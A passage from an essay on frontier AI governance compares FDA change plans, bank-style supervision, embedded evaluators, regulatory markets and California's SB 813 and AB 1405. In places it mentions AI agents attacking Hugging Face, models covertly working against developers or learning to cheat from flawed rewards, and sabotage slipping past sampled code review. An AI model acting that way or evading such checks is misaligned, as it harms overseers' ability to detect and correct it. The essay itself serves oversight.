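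The 5-point limit has to be measured from the approved version. If it were measured from the latest one, five updates of five points each could take the model from 10% to 35% without triggering it. The interval also gives the developer a reason to run plenty of tests, because a smaller sample produces a wider interval, which makes it harder for an update to pass.

A developer whose model must score below a ceiling on dangerous capabilities benefits if its testers make only a half-hearted attempt to draw those capabilities out. The maker of the eye software has to clear a floor, so it wants a high score and will try to get the best out of its product. Someone other than the developer would therefore have to run the dangerous-capability tests, or at least repeat some of them, with enough access to fine-tune the model and connect it to good tools.

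A failed test also has different consequences for a frontier model. If the September update to the retina software fails, the company can leave it uninstalled and nobody is harmed. When a frontier model crosses a ceiling, the more dangerous weights already exist on the developer's computers, where someone might steal them or staff might use them. The plan would therefore have to cover security and internal use from the moment the model fails the test.

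### Where the frontier plan breaks

Every change under an FDA plan must keep the device within its intended use. The plans depend heavily on this limit, because the intended use determines which patients belong in the test sample and when an update has become a different product. A frontier model has no single intended use. A regulator could pick a handful of dangers and set a ceiling for each, but the plan would not cover anything else the model does. That is tolerable for catastrophic risks, where the list of dangers is fairly short. Ordinary harms, such as bad legal or medical advice, could not be handled this way and are better left to rules for particular applications.

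New abilities are a harder problem. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists among the basic difficulties that dangerous capabilities can arise "unpredictably and undetected". In the FDA's intensive care example, the company noticed the unplanned ability and needed permission to advertise it. If the company had kept quiet, the ability would have had little effect, since doctors see only the alarms the software is built to give. Chatbot users can type anything, so they may find an ability that the developer never advertised or noticed. A plan can require a broad set of tests after every update, but it can set ceilings only for dangers somebody has thought of.

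Rare failures are also difficult to rule out through testing. If testers make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous help and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%, because the upper limit on that rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. At that rate, 100,000 malicious requests would produce about 300 successes. The retina software can be useful even if it misses some cases, but a regulator may not accept even one success when the request concerns a pathogen.

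Customers can also change a frontier model, whereas a hospital cannot teach its feeding-tube software to do something else. When the FDA allows different versions at different hospitals, the manufacturer plans and tests them. A frontier developer's customers write their own instructions, connect the model to their own software, and sometimes fine-tune it. These changes can make the model more capable even when the developer has changed nothing, so no trigger in the developer's plan would apply. Regular retests with the best outside software available would catch some of these gains, but only after users had them.

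Weekly updates would also make the tests less reliable. The FDA asks companies that reuse test data how they will prevent their developers from learning too much about it. A frontier developer that tested every update on the same sealed tasks would see the results 52 times a year, and could unintentionally train its models to do well on those tasks. It would help if an outside tester held the tasks and reported only a pass or a fail, and if new tasks were added regularly, but writing good tasks is slow and expensive.

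### The nuclear and European versions

10 CFR 50.59, the NRC rule that lets reactor operators make minor changes themselves, uses eight written tests rather than a list of permitted changes. Under four of them, a change must not make known accidents or equipment failures more than minimally more likely or more harmful. Under two others, it must not create a new type of accident or a failure with a new kind of result. The last two protect the limits on the barriers that hold in radioactive material and the calculation methods used in the safety analysis. The operator sends the NRC a summary of its evaluations at least every 24 months.

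This suits frontier AI better in one respect, because a developer often cannot say months ahead what it will want to change. The conditions about surprises and methods are worth copying. A developer could go ahead with an update only if it gave the model no dangerous ability that the original evaluation had left out, and only if the developer was still using the agreed tests. The FDA's ventilator example follows the same principle, since a company that changes both the product and the test cannot soundly compare the new version with the old one.

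The other tests carry over less well. Frontier developers lack the accident lists and failure records that reactor engineers have, so they would be judging their own changes against a vague standard. The NRC's resident inspectors also make a reactor operator's self-assessment more credible. A 24-month reporting interval would be far too long for models that change weekly, and same-day notice of each update would make more sense.

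The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach but does not require anything as detailed as the FDA's protocol. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". If the system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider has to review the planned changes beforehand.

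Article 43(4) would not settle the matter for a frontier model, because the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do not include a conformity assessment. European lawmakers are also considering a proposal to add change plans to medical device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* points out that such plans help only with changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and that anticipating them is often impossible for innovative AI. That objection is stronger for a frontier developer.

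### Limits of regulating the version

The closest published scheme for frontier models is the notice procedure for safety fixes in Salvador's *Certified Safe*, but it does not include a list of pre-approved changes with pass marks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, however, concludes from the weekly updates that the model is the wrong thing to regulate, and suggests regulating the firm. That could cover all of the firm's models, whether released or used internally, along with its research practices and its approach to safety and security.

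A regulator could require full approval for a large new model or the publication of weights, let a change plan cover routine updates, and allow a longer list of changes to companies that test and report well. The FDA already refuses plans to some companies with poor quality controls. A frontier AI regulator would have more reason to do so, because it would rely on the developer to notice unplanned changes.

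## Supervising developers the way banks are examined

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues for supervising AI developers much as examiners supervise banks. The short essay, written for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, summarises his longer article. Ball and Ramakrishnan also recommend regulating the firm instead of each model, and supervision of this kind could be one way to do it.

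### The argument for supervision

Wills starts from the premise that developers know much more than officials about their models, while the most serious risks are still speculative. Rules written in advance could therefore restrict harmless work, miss the real danger and quickly go out of date. But if the government waits until the danger is clear, it will lack the experts and inside information it needs. He would have officials start learning now and hold off on rigid rules.

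He defines supervision as officials' power to get private information from a firm without opening a formal investigation, combined with discretion over how to respond. Congress would ban certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. This is a form of licensing, but a developer could qualify without submitting any test results.

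The supervisors would begin with regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and tests. They could then ask for more information about anything that worried them, read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff at every level. They would also see models that a company was using internally and had not announced. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

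Wills's full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. The last condition is the hardest to establish for AI.

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how continuous supervision works in banking. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The teams spend most of their time reading daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. They also meet bank staff and ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They mainly judge whether the bank manages its risks well, and look at the underlying data when an answer seems inadequate. An AI supervisor could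 do the same by auditing a developer's safety process and repeating a test whose result looked surprising.

The essay considers a permanent desk at the company optional, because British regulators tend to supervise banks without one. AI supervisors could do much of their work remotely, but the essay suggests that they examine model weights at the developer's offices, so that there is no second copy to steal. It also suggests that supervisors would have little interest in training algorithms, which are commercially sensitive. That is doubtful, because a flaw in how a company rewards a model during training can teach the model to cheat.

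Dedicated teams are expensive, but only three to six American companies work at the frontier, according to the essay. Fees from those companies could pay for the teams, as is common in finance.

### How supervision fails

Wills accepts that supervisors can act arbitrarily, leave firms unsure how to comply, or obstruct useful products. The information supervisors hold also makes them a target for hackers. His main worry about their independence is that they may defer too much to the companies, especially when the companies pay much higher salaries than the government.

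Money is only one cause of regulatory capture. An examiner who spends years among clever and well-regarded people may come to see problems as they do. The public would struggle to notice, since examiners promise confidentiality to get firms to cooperate. The LessWrong essay argues that most complaints about supervision apply to any regulation, but concedes that supervision tends to make capture worse.

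Wills's article lists several remedies. Supervisors would move to a different firm at least every five years and wait several years before taking a job at one they had supervised. More than one agency would share the work, and examiners would study the same question at several companies at once, which would make a lenient team easier to spot. Five years seems too long for AI because developers change so much in that time, but faster rotation would lose some of the knowledge that dedicated teams are meant to build.

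The government's shortage of AI experts would limit supervision as much as it would limit licensing. Wills hopes that the chance to make important decisions will attract some experts who could earn more elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised the staffing problem in its comments on a proposal for mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff to test models on time.

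Even experts can struggle to examine an AI developer. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that they had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Government examiners would have the same trouble, though a permanent team would at least know where to look for evidence.

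Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 while the Federal Reserve and California's state regulator were supervising it. Its assets had roughly tripled in two years. It had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and many depositors then tried to withdraw their money at once. Its regulatory capital left out most of those losses, so the bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it collapsed.

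Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review the following month. He blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not made it fix problems quickly enough once they found them. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr also blamed looser rules and a change in the agency's culture, as staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting.

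The case is awkward for Wills because the supervisors had both of the powers he describes. They knew about many of the problems and used their discretion to wait. An AI supervisor would face even more pressure to wait, since it would be warning about a harm that has never happened, at a company whose revenue is growing quickly. The failure is a good reason to set deadlines that supervisors cannot quietly extend, though it does not show that a fixed rule would have worked better, since the capital ratios also failed to reveal the danger.

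### The Americans for Responsible Innovation plan

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that backed the Romney bill, published a plan for bank-style examination under binding federal standards. ARI had already argued in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. Some states require developers to publish a safety framework, a written policy on how they find and manage severe risks, but a developer can write a weak one or weaken a good one later.

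ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover companies that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for their frameworks in five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- hacking
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation, including influence operations
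- loss of control and other dangers from models acting on their own

The regulator could add areas but not drop any of these. It could change the technical requirements as the science improved, as long as no change reduced the public's margin of safety. The standards would cover models used inside the company as well as released ones.

Officials would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. One team would test the models. Another, modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing teams at the largest banks, would examine how the company works. The government needs both because even if testers can find that a model has crossed a danger threshold, it takes examiners to find that the developer never tested for this or ignored the result.

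Under ARI's plan, the government would do all the examining at first. Private verifiers would come in only where the regulator certifies that enough accredited ones exist, whereas some rival plans rely mainly on them. The government and a verifier chosen by the developer would then both examine the developer in each area. In the last phase, the government would assign a second verifier to work alongside the one the developer chose, so a company could no longer rely on finding a lenient one. A marked difference between the two verifiers' findings would prompt a review. The government would do some examinations itself in every phase and would never delegate the judgement of whether a framework is adequate.

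ARI gives automated AI research its own reporting system because such research could speed up every other risk and outpace the standards. Developers would report to the regulator each quarter and within four business days of discovering a material change, an arrangement adapted from listed companies' reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The reports would state how much computation is used for autonomous work, what share of the output people check, and whether staff have the time to assess it properly and the ability to step in before the company uses it. They would be confidential, except for public summaries of safety and oversight. A developer could not be punished solely for an honest report, but it could be punished for lying.

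If all this failed, named senior officials could order a halt to a model's development, internal use or release, or order its recall. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The court could uphold the order only with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

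Requiring proof of imminent harm is a sensible limit on a drastic power, but it fits poorly with the uncertainty that makes supervision attractive. Examiners may have good reason to distrust a model long before they can meet that standard. ARI would have each framework state when the developer must stop, including when a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute. That could work well if the required conditions are precise. The plan leaves open which agency would write them and how large the penalties would be.

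ARI's plan has no general licensing requirement, so a developer that meets the standards could release a model without the government's permission. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Compliance would not protect a developer from lawsuits, and states could impose stricter rules.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept a form of supervision voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September. The Hugging Face attack had strengthened the case for embedded evaluators. It arose during development, so testing the final version of a model could not have caught it, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary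 for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued. Apollo tests models for signs that they secretly work against their developers.

On 29 September President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Blumenthal dismissed at the next day's hearing. The one-page accord lists four safety measures, including a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. It does not explain how the reviews should work, according to Reuters. Anthropic has since mentioned the accord when announcing its evaluators, and OpenAI said that its own assessments supported its commitments under it, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

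The first dispute was about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Yet both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it would remove only confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

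The companies were also considering a rule barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent the same team from comparing companies, and such comparison is one of the better remedies for capture.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluating the company. Accenture is the most questionable choice, because Anthropic pays for its work and the two companies already run a joint business group. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they do other significant business, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

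In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators.

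OpenAI named its assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
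| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; also publishes findings |

These terms give outsiders much more than a final model to test. Apollo will see unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour, and can publicly explain what it could not check. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

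The terms still give assessors less access than employees have. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Banks bar staff from discussing work on personal accounts so that supervisors can read the messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

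Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators, but concluded on 28 November that it did not meet Altman's promise. That seems right. Anthropic has come closer, at least on paper, though METR's access is too recent to judge by results. Unlike bank examiners, embedded evaluators can publish what they find. But they cannot order a developer to change anything, and a company that dislikes their conclusions can decline to invite them back.

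### What could replace capital ratios

Bank examiners compare a firm's figures with rules and with decades of losses at other banks. The LessWrong essay acknowledges that AI has no agreed measure of safety comparable to Value at Risk, a bank's estimate of how much it could lose over a period at a stated level of confidence. It argues that this strengthens the case for flexible supervision, since rules depend on good measures even more than supervisors do. That is true, but a supervisor without a good measure will also find it harder to justify an unpopular order.

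Bank supervision transfers best to AI where examiners don't need to measure danger. An examiner can ask whether a developer tested a model before using it internally, who had the power to stop the project, and what staff did when a monitor raised an alarm. However, an AI supervisor could not yet show which of these controls prevent disasters. Researchers can compare old bank ratings with later bank failures, but AI has no comparable record.

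Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a substitute for ratios. Developers make specific safety claims, and evaluators try to confirm or refute them. At OpenAI, Apollo will check the claim that models have not tried to undermine controls during internal use. An outsider can investigate that with the right records. But a set of claims does not produce a score, and each developer might choose claims it expects evaluators to confirm. A supervisor would need to require the same core claims from every developer.

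ARI's reports would supply real numbers, but these would need some interpretation. Suppose a developer's AI agents make 200,000 changes to its code in a quarter, and staff check a random 2% of them. If 50 of the changes contain sabotage, the chance that staff check at least one of those is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Checking 10% would raise the chance above 99%. But even at that rate, a single sabotaged change would go unchecked nine times out of ten, and the calculation assumes that reviewers would recognise any sabotage they check. The checking rate measures the company's diligence, much as loan-review records do for a bank, but provides little evidence of how dangerous its models are.

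Incident reports could gradually replace loss data. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. A supervisor that collected such cases and near misses from every developer could learn which failures usually come first. All developers would need to use the same definition of an incident, or those that reported more honestly would look more dangerous. The supervisor would still have little evidence about the worst accidents. It could add a version of banks' stress tests, giving every developer the same simulated attack or rogue agent and comparing the responses.

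Capital gives a bank time to fix a problem, and a shortfall triggers penalties that don't depend on an examiner's willingness to act. AI developers have no full equivalent yet. The nearest are strong security and a tested ability to shut a model down, and nobody knows how much of either is enough.

A legislature could still copy the automatic penalties by tying them to overdue fixes. For example, a developer that left a serious finding open past its deadline could lose the right to start a larger training run until an examiner confirmed the fix. This would address the failure Barr found at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors let findings accumulate. It would also make examiners more cautious about calling a finding serious, and developers would spend a lot of effort arguing that theirs were not.

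## Regulatory markets: licensing the private regulators

Americans for Responsible Innovation would bring in private verifiers only after government examiners had done the work for a while. An older proposal relies on private regulators from the start. The government would license them, and every developer would have to hire one. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out the proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and expanded it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

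### How the market would work

The government would first decide what outcome it wants, for example a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private businesses and nonprofits would then apply for licences to regulate. To get and keep a licence, a regulator would have to show that its approach achieves the required outcome. The government would license several regulators in each field, so that they compete for clients.

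A developer would have to sign a contract with a licensed private regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. The contract, together with the government's authorisation, would let the regulator impose requirements on its clients and collect fines. Officials would oversee the market and leave the daily work to the regulators.

The government would therefore license private regulators instead of developers. Officials would not approve individual models, but the law would require developers to have a regulator. The government would judge each regulator by how well its clients behave, which takes fewer AI experts than testing every model. Regulators could pay market salaries and change their methods without waiting for Congress. One regulator might put staff in a developer's offices, while another might monitor models automatically.

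Withdrawing permission gets harder, though, because when the government revokes a regulator's licence, all of its clients need a new regulator at once, including those that did nothing wrong. Officials will hesitate to do that if the regulator serves half the industry. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 left four large firms to audit most big American companies, and governments have had reason to avoid losing another. Frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen American developers, so it could probably support only two or three regulators.

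### An example with invented numbers

Suppose one new model in ten has a serious flaw, and a flaw missed before release causes $1 billion of damage. The developer expects to pay only $20 million of that, because victims often cannot trace the harm to its model. Each week of delay costs the developer $1 million. It can choose from three licensed regulators. The money columns in the table are in millions of dollars per model.

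| Regulator | Fee | Length of review | Serious flaws found | Expected damages the developer pays | Developer's total cost | Expected damage to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 4 | 8 weeks | 70% | 0.6 | 12.6 | 30 |
| Birch | 3 | 2 weeks | 90% | 0.2 | 5.2 | 10 |
| Cedar | 2 | 1 week | 30% | 1.4 | 4.4 | 70 |

If Ash and Birch were the only private regulators a developer could hire, competition would improve oversight without any official needing to know which testing tools were best. Birch has built better tools, so it finds more flaws in less time, and the developer would hire it to save money. Ash would then have to improve or lose its clients.

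Cedar barely inspects the models. The developer saves $0.8 million by hiring Cedar instead of Birch, while the expected damage to everyone rises by $60 million. Birch may then have to make its inspections less thorough to keep its clients.

The government could recheck some approved models and fine regulators for each flaw they missed. Regulators would pass the expected fines on in their fees. If officials rechecked one model in ten and always found the flaw, the fine would have to exceed about $133 million to cancel Cedar's advantage. That is 67 times Cedar's fee, and a small firm would go bankrupt before paying it. If officials rechecked every model, a fine of about $13 million would be enough, but the government would then have to hire most of the testers that the market was supposed to make unnecessary.

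*Both eyes open* (2023) uses evolutionary game theory, in which firms gradually adopt the most profitable strategy, to study how the government should pay regulators. It warns against rewarding them only for the unsafe behaviour they catch. Developers would learn how much effort each regulator makes and adjust their behaviour, so a regulator that invested in better tests might catch nobody and earn nothing. The paper recommends rewarding regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

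That remedy works only if the government finds out about the misses. If serious flaws occurred in one model in 1,000 and Cedar reviewed 30 models a year, it would miss a flawed model about once every 48 years, and even a complete recheck would rarely reveal a difference between Cedar and Birch. Catastrophic risks are probably closer to this case than to the first version of the example. The government would then have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, which would take the expertise it lacked.

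*Both eyes open* also discusses where the regulators would come from. Developers' staff might leave to found them, AI companies might buy them, or existing institutions might take most of the business. Most of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI invited in this autumn are small research groups, but one is Accenture, a very large consulting firm.

### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

California has come closest to putting the idea into law. The Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025. In its first version, private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations would certify AI systems, and a certified developer would gain a legal presumption in its favour if someone sued over harm, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The bill offered this protection in place of the requirement to buy oversight that Clark and Hadfield had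 proposed.

A developer that faces less liability has less reason to choose a strict certifier. If certification removed the whole $20 million exposure in the example, hiring Cedar instead of Birch would save the developer $2 million per model, up from $0.8 million. A presumption that a plaintiff could rebut would have a similar but smaller effect.

Lawmakers rewrote the bill several times. By January 2026 the bill, sponsored by the nonprofit Fathom, would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). A later version, analysed by a California Assembly committee, kept the commission and also covered audits against an "advanced safety standard" that could have gone beyond what state law requires. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has no commission and defines a covered audit as a check on the internal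 controls a company needs to comply with state law.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, so verifiers can still compete on method. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. A verifier may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but not payment that depends on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a verifier's designation, and must consider grounds that include misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

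The law lacks three parts of a regulatory market. It does not require any developer to hire a verifier, set an outcome for verifiers to achieve, or give them the power to fine or restrict a client. Verifiers must report every year on their methods and on changes to their governance and funding, but not on their audit findings, so the state will have little information for telling a strict verifier from a lax one.

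Only one sentence of the original offer remains, and it concerns lawsuits. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The provision is much weaker than a presumption, and better for the public because a court can still ask who did the audit and how thorough it was.

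The companion law, AB 1405, is stricter. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the agency. California will therefore require auditors, but not developers, to get permission to operate.

Under AB 1405, an auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or employment interest could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of that audit at the audited company in the past 12 months. Its report must list the deficiencies it found and how to fix them, and it must keep its records for at least ten years. A plaintiff who obtained such a report could use it in court against a company that had ignored the advice.

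The agency can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. But a covered audit can only be as demanding as the state law it checks compliance with. Under California's 2025 frontier AI law, an auditor could confirm that a company follows its safety framework even if the framework is weak.

According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that a Californian regime could add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". Neither law requires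 developers to hire an auditor, so they can still assess themselves.

In an executive order of 18 September, Newsom brought the deadline for the verifier criteria forward to 1 May 2027 and the opening of the registry forward to 2027. He also asked the agency to work with national experts and report by 16 November 2026 on several stronger measures, according to Mondaq. These include placing verifiers inside frontier developers, having verifiers check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and creating a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government would verify. Any of these could give the verifiers the customers they lack, but making them compulsory would probably take another statute.

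Virginia has also taken up a study of independent verifiers, and SB 315 in Illinois provides for annual audits. Requiring audits creates demand for auditors, though once a year is infrequent for models that change every week. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would give private verifiers a role as well.

### A FINRA for AI

The securities industry has a different kind of private regulator. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The firms fund it, and those that sell securities to the public generally have to join, so they cannot choose a milder regulator.

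In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggested that industry should provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive experts and a lot of computation. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported that independent experts would hold a majority on the board and that Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year.

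Any model that scored above certain thresholds on benchmarks chosen by the body would count as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public. Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. They would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security tests. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train for them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

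Hassabis's proposal would require a frontier model to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States, once the tests had proved "effective and robust". That would amount to licensing, but he does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, and the companies paying for the body would have an interest in that decision. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called for a clear plan for moving from a voluntary system to a mandatory one, and for independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

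Hassabis expects developers to want the frontier label for its prestige. That may be true while the review is voluntary, but once it is compulsory, a developer would have some reason to keep a model's scores just below the frontier threshold.

The proposal quickly gained support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it and that Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency, modelled on the FAA, with the power from its first day to block a release.

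The same week, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and Trump had not yet seen it. Their sources were anonymous, and they could not establish how the agency would be funded or what tests it would require. The SEC was probably chosen more for its legal authority than for its technical expertise. Kahn notes that it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory body. Its staff's work on financial disclosure does not prepare them to judge whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

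Neither plan had publicly produced a regulator by early December 2026. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The administration turned to the voluntary White House accord instead. Its Super Intelligence Force, set up on 4 October, has until the start of February 2027 to recommend how to oversee the technology, according to *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (MeriTalk, 2026). It could still recommend a FINRA-style body.

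A single regulator with compulsory membership would solve the problem of Cedar, since developers could not choose a more lenient one. But it would have no rival to push it to improve, and it would still depend on the industry for funding.

FINRA's record gives some grounds for concern. Kahn cites its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA had not applied its new "restricted" label for high-risk firms to any firm in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has an interest in finding FINRA lax. Bennett's criticism carries more weight because he ran FINRA's enforcement.

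### When the regulated pay the regulator

Credit rating agencies are the closest existing thing to a regulatory market. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the SEC recognised certain agencies, and banking rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. The companies that issued the securities chose and paid the agencies. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of mortgage securities, 83% of which were later downgraded, according to the commission that Congress appointed to investigate the crisis.

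The agencies had also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country, so the conflict of interest was not the only cause. The effect of who pays is easier to see in an earlier episode. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Researchers later compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Standard & Poor's had been stricter until it too started charging issuers, after which the gap disappeared.

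Aircraft certification has a similar conflict of interest, because the FAA lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, congressional investigators found that some of these employees had not passed safety concerns on to the FAA. AI verifiers at least work for a separate firm, but a firm with only a handful of possible clients may depend on each of them almost as much as an employee depends on an employer.

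California's ban on fees that depend on the result is a sensible minimum, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved, because a verifier knows it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. The White House accord is less strict. Its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, and each company will pick its own.

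Assigning the verifier is a stronger remedy. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested it with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India, where factories had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most.

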